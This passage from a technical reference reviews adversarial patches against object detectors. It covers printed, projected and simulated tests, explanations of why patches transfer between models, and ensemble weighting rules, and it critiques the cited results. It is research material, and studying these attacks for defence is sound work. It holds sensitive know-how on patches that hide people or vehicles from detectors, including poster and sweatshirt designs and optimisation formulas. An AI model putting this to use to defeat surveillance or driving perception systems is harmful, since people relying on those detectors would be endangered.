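| SSD | 0 | 0 | 31 | 15 |

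The collapse in targeted success disappears when the patches are printed and photographed. The printed patches did better on Faster R-CNN than the digital ones, although they were smaller on average. The digital patches succeeded in seven of 100 images, so chance may explain part of the difference. In the 11 photographs where the patch filled more than a tenth of the picture, it produced its target every time on Faster R-CNN and never on SSD.

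Untargeted success halves on all three detectors. RetinaNet's rate is 88% of the surrogate's digitally and 83% in print, and SSD's is 39% digitally and 37% in print. For these patches, printing therefore reduced success by about the same proportion on an unfamiliar detector as on the surrogate. If that held generally, a digital transfer test and a printed test on the surrogate alone would be enough to roughly predict printed success on another detector. The pattern is less regular for patches made on the other two detectors, which kept between 26% and 55% of their untargeted success in print, depending on the target detector.

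Size also explains why printed patches made on SSD produced their target class in 14% of photographs on Faster R-CNN but in only 6% on SSD itself. SSD reported very little in small patches, whichever detector they were made on. Where the SSD patches filled less than a tenth of the picture, SSD reported the target in 1% of photographs and Faster R-CNN in 11%. Larger SSD patches worked better on SSD than on Faster R-CNN, with rates of 41% against 32% in the 22 photographs with medium patches and 67% against 33% in the 12 with large ones.

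### What the photographs cannot separate

Some of the untargeted successes have little to do with the optimised pattern. In the digital test, square patches often made detectors report a kite, and round ones a doughnut. In the photographs, detectors also reported umbrellas, frisbees and sports balls for round patches, and televisions, handbags and books for square ones. The researchers suspect that detectors often report kites because kites share the patches' bright colours. A plain bright disc might therefore produce many of the same errors.

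Round patches worked much better than square ones in print. Round patches made on Faster R-CNN caused some false detection on that model in 59% of photographs, compared with 26% for square ones. On RetinaNet the rates were 48% and 19%. Square patches had done slightly better in digital tests, so the advantage of round ones may come from the photographs, or from how a flat disc looks to a detector outdoors.

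The 60 patches do not include a blank or noise-filled card of the same size. Without one, the transfer ratio used elsewhere in this reference cannot be computed, and the untargeted rates may overstate how well the attack works and how well it transfers. The targeted rates are less affected. For printed patches, five of the six targeted rates on unseen detectors were 5% or less.

### Posters and sweatshirts

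Wu and colleagues tested printed hiding patches by photographing people holding posters at 15 locations. They used ten designs, two distances and two heights, and took 630 pictures, including some without a poster. Three of the designs were controls: a white sheet, a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles their YOLOv2 patch, and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box for the person, and a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person.

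The upside-down poster did poorly, which is good evidence that the upright poster's effect depends on its particular pattern. The two posters have the same area, colours and shapes, so the upside-down one is a stricter control than a grey square.

Posters harmed the FPN version of Faster R-CNN least, and only slightly, although the YOLOv2 patch had harmed it badly in the digital test. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, although no patch had been made on it. Wu and colleagues suggest that FCOS fails because it scores how close each point lies to the centre of an object, and a poster hides the middle of the person. However, the control posters hid the same area without fooling FCOS, so covering the centre is not enough to cause the failure.

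Wu and colleagues then printed eight designs on clothing and took 360 photographs of one person at ten locations, including some without any of the designs. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, but they did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS was the easiest detector to fool with a poster but was quite robust to the clothing, so the ranking of detectors on posters did not hold for clothing. They think FCOS may have resisted the clothing because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in its training pictures than a rectangular poster does.

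The clothing looked more effective by average precision than by success rate, because the detectors often split the wearer into several boxes instead of missing the person. Wu and colleagues also found that simulating creases in the fabric while optimising a patch made it worse, even on shirts.

### What printing costs when the detector stays the same

Tests on the surrogate itself separate the loss from printing from the loss caused by a change of model.

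To find out why printed patches work less well than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made what they call paper dolls. They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid small printed patches over the people in them and photographed the result. The dolls evaded YOLOv2 only slightly better than the full-size posters did. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression, because the small printouts were faithful copies. That is plausible, but they had also suggested that digital patches benefit from artefacts around their pasted edges. Neither the dolls nor the posters have such edges, so the experiment cannot rule out this explanation.

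Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured a larger loss in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. They made patches for five objects with two versions of the DPatch attack, one on YOLOv3 and one on Faster R-CNN, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so less than a quarter of the effect survived on the same detectors. The patches were made with a software library's default settings, and patches designed for printing might lose less.

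Biton and colleagues also report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. But this measure counts even the slightest change, and 78% of pixels differed between photographs of an undisturbed scene taken 30 seconds apart.

The position of a patch affects how much of its strength survives printing and photographing. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patches on a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO and then on overhead pictures of cars. Every test uses that one detector, so "transfer" in the title means only the step from screen to print. They compared a patch on the car's roof with three strips laid around the car. The table gives results for a street seen from about 40 metres up. The last two columns show how much of the detector's objectness score remained, so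 lower is better for the attacker.

| Placement | mAP, random patch | mAP, optimised patch | Objectness left, digital | Objectness left, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.01 | 5.98 | 27% | 20% to 34% |
| Strips around the car | 27.28 | 7.46 | 14% | 43% and 75% |

The roof patch kept nearly all of its digital strength when printed, while the strips lost most of theirs. The digital and printed figures average the scores slightly differently, so only the large gap is meaningful. Woo and Lee explain that a roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas the strips depend on the background and on their exact placement relative to the car. In a car park seen from a drone at about 60 metres, the roof patch left 21%, 51% and 75% of the objectness score in three tests.

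In the digital tests, mAP was 56.22 without a patch. The optimised roof patch lowered it by 50 points and a random one by 36. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, which is true for the objectness score, where the random patch caused only a 29% reduction, but not for mAP. They list no random patch among the printed tests. The worst car-park result was a 25% reduction in the score, less than the random patch achieved digitally on the street images.

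Their finding about weather has the same problem. They conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation made the patches weaker, and the objectness scores support this. But the patches optimised with simulated weather lowered mAP more than those optimised without it in all three placements they tested digitally.

It is also unclear where the results for printed patches come from. Their caption cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues on attacks against an aerial detector, but Woo and Lee do not say whether they reused its measurements, so these results may not be independent evidence.

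### Optimising a patch with a projector

If the camera and the medium cause the loss, one remedy is to include them in the optimisation. Biton and colleagues do this with PAPLA, a system that uses a projector instead of a printer. The projector shines the current patch onto an object, a camera photographs the scene, and the program updates the patch from the photograph. Colour errors, lighting and camera noise therefore affect every step, and the patch does not have to move from the screen to another medium.

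Biton and colleagues tested whether these patches also work on other detectors. For patches made on Faster R-CNN, they report a mean confidence drop of 52.4%, against 39.1% for patches made and applied digitally. Both means include Faster R-CNN itself, so they mix transfer with success on the surrogate. The table separates the two, using averages we calculated from the published results on a potted plant, a car, a stop sign and a cup.

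| Patch made on | Tested on | Fall in confidence, digital patch | Fall in confidence, projected patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 30.4% | 64.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Four other detectors | 41.4% | 49.3% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | 26.9% | 84.9% |
| YOLOv3 | Four other detectors | 17.9% | 22.5% |

The projector greatly strengthened the patches on their own surrogates but added only 5 to 8 points on other detectors. Even that gain is uncertain, because across the 15 combinations of object and unseen detector for the Faster R-CNN patches, the projected and digital patches each did better in six and tied in three. Optimising through the camera seems to prevent most of the loss from moving a patch into the physical world, but little of the loss from moving it to a different detector.

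The comparison also leaves out how well a printed patch transfers to the same detectors. The digital patches made on Faster R-CNN harmed the four other detectors more than they harmed Faster R-CNN, which suggests that some of the harm comes from covering part of a small object with anything at all. A blank rectangle of projected light would have tested this, but the comparison had no such control.

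These patches are not universal either, because Biton and colleagues fitted each one to a single stationary object seen by one camera. The method needs a clear line of sight and a suitable surface, and it does not work on moving objects. Detection confidence fell by 100% on light-coloured cups but by only 45% on a blue one. Outdoors, a projected patch reduced a parked car's score from 0.95 to zero on YOLOv4, the model they had optimised it for.

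### Simulating the street

Photographing patches is slow, and the light and angle vary from one photograph to the next. Two benchmarks deal with this by simulating different parts of a physical test.

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) use real photographs and simulate only the patch. They collected 14,651 traffic signs from street pictures and fitted two adjustments to each sign. The first tilts and stretches the patch to match the sign's angle. The second matches the light by replacing the patch's pixel values $P$ with $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. To choose these adjustments, they photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch and measured how closely different methods reproduced the printed patch's appearance.

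They then made one patch for each type of sign, with full access to the detector, and compared the result with the common shortcut of pasting a drawing of a sign onto a random background. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a ten-inch square patch, on the version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign.

| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs with matched light and angle |
|---|---|---|
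| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 |

The less realistic test roughly doubled the apparent success rate. When Hingun and colleagues removed the lighting adjustment from the realistic version, success rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 points on YOLOF, a one-stage detector. Removing the angle adjustment had a smaller effect. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that much of the loss occurs between the printed surface and the detector's input.

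Their tests across detectors are much narrower, and they report them for detectors hardened by adversarial training with patches. On hardened Faster R-CNN, a patch made on ordinary YOLOF succeeded on 3.2% of signs, and one made on hardened YOLOF succeeded on 7.0%. On hardened YOLOF, a patch made on ordinary Faster R-CNN succeeded on 13.5%. Patches from other detectors fooled hardened DINO at rates of 0.2% or less.

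Those numbers mostly reflect the hardening. Patches made directly on the three hardened detectors succeeded on only 5.1%, 17.7% and 0.1% of signs, so there was little effect to transfer. The results are good evidence that adversarial training blocks transferred patches as well as direct ones, but poor evidence about ordinary detectors. White-box success rates on ordinary detectors were 28% to 39%, which is a rough upper limit on what a transferred patch of that size would likely achieve. All the detectors were also trained on the same collection of traffic signs, which may make transfer easier than against a private system.

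*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) simulates the whole scene in CARLA, a driving simulator. It applies 23 published attacks to virtual vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs and runs 48 detectors on the images, in over 8,000 evaluations. The weather, sun position, camera distance and camera angle are the same for every attack, which photographers cannot arrange in the real world. The attacks' designers made the patterns beforehand on far fewer than 48 detectors, so most pairings of attack and detector must be tests of transfer.

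The benchmark can compare attacks fairly, but its success rates don't directly measure how well printed patches transfer. Lian and colleagues define success as one minus the ratio of the detector's score on attacked images to its score on clean ones. They also provide images with random noise on the objects, but the formula does not subtract the drop in score that the noise causes. Several of the attacks camouflage an entire vehicle and can cover far more of the object than a patch. The simulator loads each pattern as an exact digital texture, so the results don't reflect printing errors.

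## Why do some patches transfer and others fail?

The main explanations of transfer, which are not mutually exclusive, concern the features that models learn, the salience of the patch, how each model's errors respond to small changes, and how closely the optimisation fits the patch to its surrogate model.

Most direct tests of these ideas used faint perturbations of whole images, and their results may not carry over to patches. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) reports that universal noise and universal patches behaved very differently even when optimised for the same objective. The table gives each explanation's main prediction and the state of the evidence from patches.

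| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence from patches |
|---|---|---|
| Models share features | Patches transfer better between models with similar training data and design | Mostly supportive, but indirect |
| Patches are extremely salient | The patch dominates the network's response, and a detector reports it but still finds other objects | Mixed |
| Gradients align and the surrogate's loss is smooth | Better-aligned pairs and smoother surrogates give more transfer | Indirect only |
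| Patches overfit their surrogate | More varied images and models help, even if they weaken the patch on the surrogate | Mostly supportive, with exceptions |

### Features that models share

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are "non-robust", meaning that a change too faint for people to notice can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training encourages models to use any useful feature, so two models trained on similar photographs will probably rely on many of the same non-robust ones.

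"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations contain signals that help a network classify ordinary photographs. Each training photograph was altered faintly until a standard classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored with that label. To a person, almost the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. The network must have learned mostly from signals added by the perturbations, though a little information from the original photographs can leak into such a dataset.

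"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports training five network designs on images that had been slightly altered to make a ResNet-50 predict a chosen class, then labelled with that class. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary models of that design. This is good evidence that shared features cause transfer, at least for faint perturbations.

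Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker can make. A classifier that looks for fur may withstand faint noise, but a patch can add fur to the image. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, found that many of their patches contained fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class, so patches may exploit features that people would recognise too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are entangled with robust, meaningful ones, so the two kinds may not be sharply separate.

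Some patch results fit the shared-feature account. In the robot experiment, patches transferred better when the surrogate was trained on the same kind of data as the target model. Pintor and colleagues' patches rarely produced their target class on adversarially trained networks, which rely less on brittle features. Detector design also matters. *TPatch* (2024), which tests patches that act only when a trigger is present, reports average success of 86% between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 but 49% between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN.

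Shared training data isn't enough to make patches transfer reliably, since all 28 detectors in Bayer and colleagues' study were trained on COCO and patches still transferred very unevenly between them. Models may respond more similarly to small details than to large patterns. *Energy Attack* (2021) compared tiles cut from faint perturbations made on different models, and the similarity between models fell to chance level as the tiles grew. If patches behave the same way, their large shapes may be most specific to the surrogate model.

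*Detect and Suppress* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find one associated with the presence of a patch in robot-control models. Its defence suppresses that feature when a simple probe of the model's hidden state detects an attack. If related models shared such a feature, triggering it could explain why patches transfer between them, but the study is about defence and leaves that question open.

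### Salience

Brown and colleagues' conjecture about salience explains why a patch works on its surrogate, but it can explain transfer only if the same things are salient to different models.

Karmon and colleagues tested the first part on Inception v3, using patches that covered about 2% of the picture and each worked on many images. They changed a patched picture in small steps until the network returned to the original label, and recorded which pixels had to change most. If the patch dominated the network's response, the changes should have been concentrated there. In a picture of a whale classified as a baseball, many changes fell on the whale's body. For patches aimed at "iPod" and "tree frog", the patch area hardly changed.

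They conclude that the network often doesn't identify the patch as the main cause of its error. But their test finds the pixels where a small change would do most to correct the error, which are not necessarily those responsible for the current answer. A patch could control the output and still be hard to undo with small changes.

Later studies disagree on whether a patch must be salient to the network to succeed, partly because they used different patches. *IAP* (2025) made effective patches that were deliberately hard to notice, and heat maps of the regions supporting the network's answer typically peaked outside them. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) found that in face recognition the patch drew nearly all of the activation. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), salience is unavoidable when each internal feature depends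 on only a small part of the picture, because a patch can then corrupt few features and must push those to abnormally high values.

The conjecture would explain why the toaster sticker didn't affect a detector's other detections, but it explains little about hiding attacks. In tests on real photographs, *AdvSerial* reports that its patch lowered the average score for "person" from 84.3% to 39.4%. A two-dimensional map of the detector's internal features showed that the patched people had shifted in a consistent direction. These results are easier to explain if the patch suppresses evidence of a person than if it attracts the detector's attention.

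### Gradient alignment and smoothness

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the loss, a number that rises as a model's answer gets worse. Let $\hat{g}$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss. For a small perturbation of length $\varepsilon$, the best direction on the surrogate is $\hat{g}$. The same perturbation raises the target's loss by approximately

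$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat{g}\cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

$R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A white-box attack on the target would raise its loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so $R$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers.

For an image with two pixels, a surrogate gradient of (3, 4) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a perturbation of (0.06, 0.08). On a target with gradient (4, 3), this raises the loss by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.48. A white-box attack would raise it by 0.5, so $R$ = 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. On a target with gradient (4, −3), the two terms cancel and the loss doesn't rise, although a white-box attack would again raise it by 0.5.

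Demontis and colleagues confirmed that alignment predicts transfer in small models trained on handwritten digits and Android malware. They also found that attacks built on strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss changes more smoothly, transferred better on average. An attack on an irregular loss tends to settle on a peak that other models lack.

Tests on larger image classifiers complicate this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that slight adversarial training made a model a better surrogate, while heavy adversarial training made it a worse one. They attribute this to a trade-off in which adversarial training smooths the loss but makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that gradient alignment correlated with transfer for every pair of models tested.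 But as training continued, transfer often declined after its peak while alignment stayed high, so other factors must matter too.

All of these tests used faint perturbations, and the formula assumes a small step. A patch can change a pixel from black to white, and the same pattern must work on many photographs. The gradients would have to stay aligned throughout the optimisation, on average over those photographs, and measuring $R$ once on clean images can't show whether they do.

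Published patch scores suggest that transfer depends on the surrogate itself, not just on how well it matches the target. If alignment alone decided transfer, each detector's patch would achieve the same fraction of the other's white-box effect, because $R$ is the same in both directions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, with a grey square as the control, the YOLOv2 patch lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision from 76.22 to 4.48, which is 102% of the drop that YOLOv3's own patch caused. The YOLOv3 patch lowered YOLOv2's score only from 67.75 to 31.02, or 56% of the drop from YOLOv2's own patch. This comparison is rough because mean average precision is not a loss, but the gap is wide. YOLOv2 was also the best surrogate in Wu and colleagues' tests.

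A smoother loss might explain YOLOv2's advantage, but neither study measured smoothness. Small model size does not explain it, since T-SEA patches made on YOLOv4 left the unseen detectors at an average of 14.18, while those made on the much smaller YOLOv4-tiny left them at 42.35.

### Overfitting the surrogate

Huang and colleagues compare optimising a patch with training a model. A model can fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones, and learning theory limits how large that gap is likely to be:

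$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(f) \le \hat{R}_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log(1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_S(f)$ is the average error of the model $f$ on $N$ training examples and $R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ is its expected error on new ones. The quantity $c$ measures how flexible the class of possible models is, and the bound holds with probability $1-\sigma$. For a patch, the pattern takes the place of the model, and each training example is a photograph paired with a detector. More photographs, more detectors or a less flexible patch should therefore improve transfer. T-SEA imitates these changes using one surrogate detector.

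The bound is a useful guide to direction but far too loose to predict a result. T-SEA's patches are 300 × 300 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If $c$ counts every possible patch of this size, with 256 levels per value, $\log c$ is about 1.5 million. With 614 training photographs, the square root is about 49, while a detector's confidence ranges only from 0 to 1.

The bound also assumes that the training examples are independent. With a single surrogate, every photograph is paired with the same detector, so the bound can at best cover new photographs on that detector. Adding surrogates helps less if they share training data or design. The average of ten measurements with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 is as reliable as the average of about 1.8 independent ones. Ten YOLO models with COCO weights may likewise be no more informative than a few independent detectors.

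Newer theory addresses part of this problem. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure an adversarial example by its average loss over a distribution of models. For squared error, this average is the loss of the models' mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so a good attack makes the mean prediction wrong and the models disagree. They recommend using more, and more varied, surrogates, and say their bound relaxes the independence assumption. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a related bound that tightens as the number of surrogates grows. Both papers treat surrogates as samples from a distribution of models, but a company's model trained on private images may not belong to that distribution. Yao and colleagues also tested their 54 models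 with faint perturbations, not patches.

The best evidence that patches overfit is a training change that makes a patch weaker on its surrogate but stronger on other detectors. When Huang and colleagues varied the training photographs more, the surrogate YOLOv5's score under attack rose from 13.39 to 18.47, but the average on unseen detectors fell from 48.25 to 42.42. The baseline has exactly the scores they report elsewhere for the older AdvPatch, so other training changes may have contributed. Lu and colleagues' robot test is also consistent with overfitting, since the patch that completely disabled the surrogate transferred worse than one that was slightly weaker on it.

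Wu and colleagues found that patches made on ensembles of three detectors did not beat the patch made on YOLOv2 alone. The ensemble patches should have done better if overfitting to one detector were the main reason patches fail to transfer.

Bayer and colleagues passed all 280 patches through Inception v3, an image classifier that was neither surrogate nor target, and took the features from its last convolutional layer. They then plotted the patches in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. The patches clustered by surrogate and by architecture group. Each patch started from random noise, so training on the same surrogate evidently produces similar patterns from different starting points. This is expected if patches overfit to their surrogates, although a pattern specific to one surrogate may still contain features that other detectors share.

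Patches from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s, which transferred poorly, lay furthest from the centre of the t-SNE map. This distance is weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves long distances. Overall colour doesn't explain the poor transfer, at least for YOLOv8-s, whose patches had nearly the same average red, green and blue values as the full set.

Bayer and colleagues used different losses for some groups, which may also partly explain the clusters. The losses can't be the whole cause, because RT-DETR's patches fell in outlying clusters even though RT-DETR and YOLOv9 shared the same kind of loss.

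## Does training on several models make a patch transfer better?

Optimising a patch on several surrogates usually makes it work better on unseen models, but not always. In Wu and colleagues' tests and in one later study, a patch made on one well-chosen surrogate transferred better than a patch made on a group that included that surrogate. The outcome depends on which models are in the group and how much weight each one gets.

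### The ensemble objective

An ensemble attack adds a sum over networks to the patch objective. Pintor and colleagues, who made the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns this way, write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{A}\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathcal{L}(x_j\oplus\mathbf{A}\delta,\ y_t;\ \theta_m)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ are the weights of the $M$ surrogates and $x_1,\dots,x_J$ are the training images. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the target class $y_t$. As before, $\delta$ is the patch, $\mathbf{A}$ is a random rotation and shift, and $\oplus$ is the pasting operation.

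The program starts from a patch of random pixels and pastes it into a training photograph, as it would for a single surrogate. It then runs the patched photograph through each of the three surrogates, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels for each one, and adds it to a running total. Once it has done this for all 20 training photographs, it moves the patch one step against the total, clears the total and repeats the process with the updated patch. It returns the patch after 5,000 rounds. Each step uses 60 gradients, and each finished patch uses 300,000.

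### When one model dominates the sum

When a patch is trained on the sum of several models' losses, a model with large gradients largely determines the direction of the summed gradient. Suppose a patch has two pixels, and one detector's loss has gradient (10, 0) and another's has gradient (−1, 1). The sum is (9, 1), so gradient descent moves the patch in the direction (−9, −1). With a small step size η, this changes the first loss by about −90η and the second by about +8η. The total loss falls, but the patch gets worse at fooling the second detector.

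The size of a model's gradient can have little to do with how hard the model is to fool. Some losses add up the scores of many boxes, which gives more weight to detectors that return more boxes. Other losses use confidences, and the sigmoid that converts a raw score into a confidence has a slope of 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A detector that still reports a person with confidence near 1 therefore adds very little to the total gradient, and the optimisation works mainly on detectors that the patch already partly fools.

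Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this imbalance in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*. They optimised a hiding patch on INRIA photographs using the plain sum of the losses of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. On a scale where every detector scores 100 without a patch, their patch lowered the two YOLO models to 12 and 15 but Faster R-CNN only to 41. A patch made on Faster R-CNN alone lowered that detector to 18, so the summed loss had mostly optimised the patch against the YOLO models.

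### Rules for weighting the models

The usual remedy is to give each model a weight and adjust the weights during optimisation. Researchers disagree about whether the models that are easiest or hardest to fool should get more weight.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present a method called AdvAD. It updates the weight $\alpha_m$ of each model by moving against the gradient of the total loss, then rescales the weights:

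$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

If the total is the weighted sum of the models' losses, this derivative is the loss of model $m$. Take three detectors with losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, where a high loss means that the detector still finds the object. With equal weights and a step $\eta$ of 0.1, the weights become 0.243, 0.303 and 0.303. Rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36. The detector that resists the patch most therefore loses weight, and if the losses stayed the same, its weight would reach zero after five updates. Zhu and colleagues intend this effect because they want to avoid concentrating on models with large losses.

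Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, do the opposite:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\Big\|_2^2$$

$F_i$ is the loss on model $i$, and the $K$ weights $w_i$ are never negative and sum to one. The optimisation alternates between changing the perturbation to lower the total and changing the weights to raise it. The last term penalises unequal weights. Without it, all the weight would go to the model with the highest loss, which Wang and colleagues say makes the optimisation unstable. A very large $\gamma$ turns the rule into a plain average, and $\gamma = 0$ leaves only the highest loss. In the example, one step of size 0.1 gives weights of about 0.37, 0.31 and 0.31.

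Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) use this min-max rule for hiding patches in *DOEPatch*, with $\gamma$ set to 0.1. With two models, a $\gamma$ this low makes the best weights 1 and 0 once the losses differ by 0.1, so their rule is close to the pure worst case. They use a separate setting to slow the change in the weights, because they found that fast changes make the optimisation oscillate and very slow ones make it stall.

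Yan and colleagues also favour the hardest detector, but they first put the losses on a comparable scale by dividing each detector's current loss by its average confidence on unpatched photographs. They multiply the result by the ratio of the current loss to a smoothed average of earlier losses, which rises above 1 when progress on that detector reverses. A softmax with an adjustable temperature then turns these products into weights. The table compares the rules on the same example, assuming a confidence of 1 on unpatched photographs, steady losses and a temperature of 1 for Yan and colleagues' rule.

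| Rule | Weight of the detector with loss 0.9 | Weight of each detector with loss 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Min-max | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Giving more weight to the models that the patch already fools prevents one resistant surrogate from pushing the optimisation towards a pattern that works only on that surrogate, but the patch may then barely affect detectors of that kind. Giving more weight to the hardest model produces a patch that works on every surrogate, though it is usually slightly less effective on the easy ones. Wang and colleagues show this trade-off with faint perturbations of handwritten digits. With equal weights, two of their four classifiers kept 41% and 35% accuracy while the other two kept about 1% or less. The min-max rule, which favours the hardest model, cut the first two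 to 7% and 6%, and the share of pictures that fooled all four classifiers rose from 48% to 90%. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) also reports a better worst case for an attack that has no access to gradients. Both studies measured success on models used in the optimisation, so neither is evidence of transfer.

### Results on held-out detectors

Tan and colleagues trained a patch on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 and tested it on two unseen detectors using INRIA photographs. YOLOv4's average precision fell by 50.6 points, compared with 29.1 for AdvPatch, a patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lost only 18.6 points from 90.5. A noise patch lowered YOLOv2's score by less than 4 points, so covering people probably explains little of these losses. But the two patches also differ in their loss functions, so training on a second model may not explain the whole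 gap on YOLOv4.

Zhu and colleagues trained AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and held out SSD. On COCO, AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP to 32.08, compared with 37.47 for AdvPatch, which they retrained on YOLOv5 alone, and 56.89 for a grey patch. On Pascal VOC, AdvAD's lead over AdvPatch on SSD was only 2.5 points. Their overall averages are biased toward AdvAD because they include Faster R-CNN, which was used to train AdvAD but not AdvPatch.

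They also tried other groups of surrogates, and each pair leaves one detector out. The table gives mAP on COCO.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (grey patch) | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 (held out) | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 (held out) | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 (held out) |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

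Leaving a detector out of training makes the patch only 1 to 5 points less effective on that detector than training on all three. Unexpectedly, the patch made on YOLOv5 and SSD did worse on YOLOv5 than the patch made without YOLOv5. AdvAD's weighting could have caused this by moving weight to SSD, the easier of the two, or Faster R-CNN may be the better surrogate.

For the main pair, the weighting rule hardly matters. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, scores rose by 0.3 points on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD. Removing the classification loss lowered SSD's score from 32.08 to 30.29, so the patch transferred better to SSD without that loss. This result does not support their conclusion that every part of their method contributes.

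Yan and colleagues report much larger gains from their rule. They made patches on the same three surrogates, separately and together, and tested them on four held-out detectors. The mean in the last column is not in their paper.

| Patch made on | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | DETR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grey patch) | 67.52 | 66.52 | 60.93 | 52.86 | 62.0 |
| YOLOv2 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 4.74 | 22.05 | 12.1 |
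| YOLOv3 | 66.20 | 44.39 | 39.85 | 38.84 | 47.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.27 | 10.89 | 10.18 | 18.19 | 12.4 |
| All three, plain sum | 43.70 | 16.49 | 27.10 | 38.89 | 31.5 |
| All three, weighted | 3.01 | 3.94 | 6.81 | 8.89 | 5.7 |

The plain sum did worse than the YOLOv2 patch and the Faster R-CNN patch on all four held-out detectors. Yan and colleagues say joint optimisation improves transfer to YOLOv4, but they compare it only with the patches made on YOLOv3 and the two tiny models, leaving out the two better ones. Their weighted patch beat every single-surrogate patch except on YOLOv4-tiny, where the YOLOv2 patch was slightly better. It also beat the patches they made directly on YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, so those direct patches were probably far from the best possible.

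The ablation casts doubt on whether the rule caused the whole improvement. YOLOv3-tiny scored 43.70 with the plain sum, 41.58 with only the second factor, 34.99 with only the first, and 3.01 with both. The second factor stays near 1 unless a loss jumps, so the full rule should behave much like the first factor alone. Repeated runs from different random seeds would show whether the improvement is stable.

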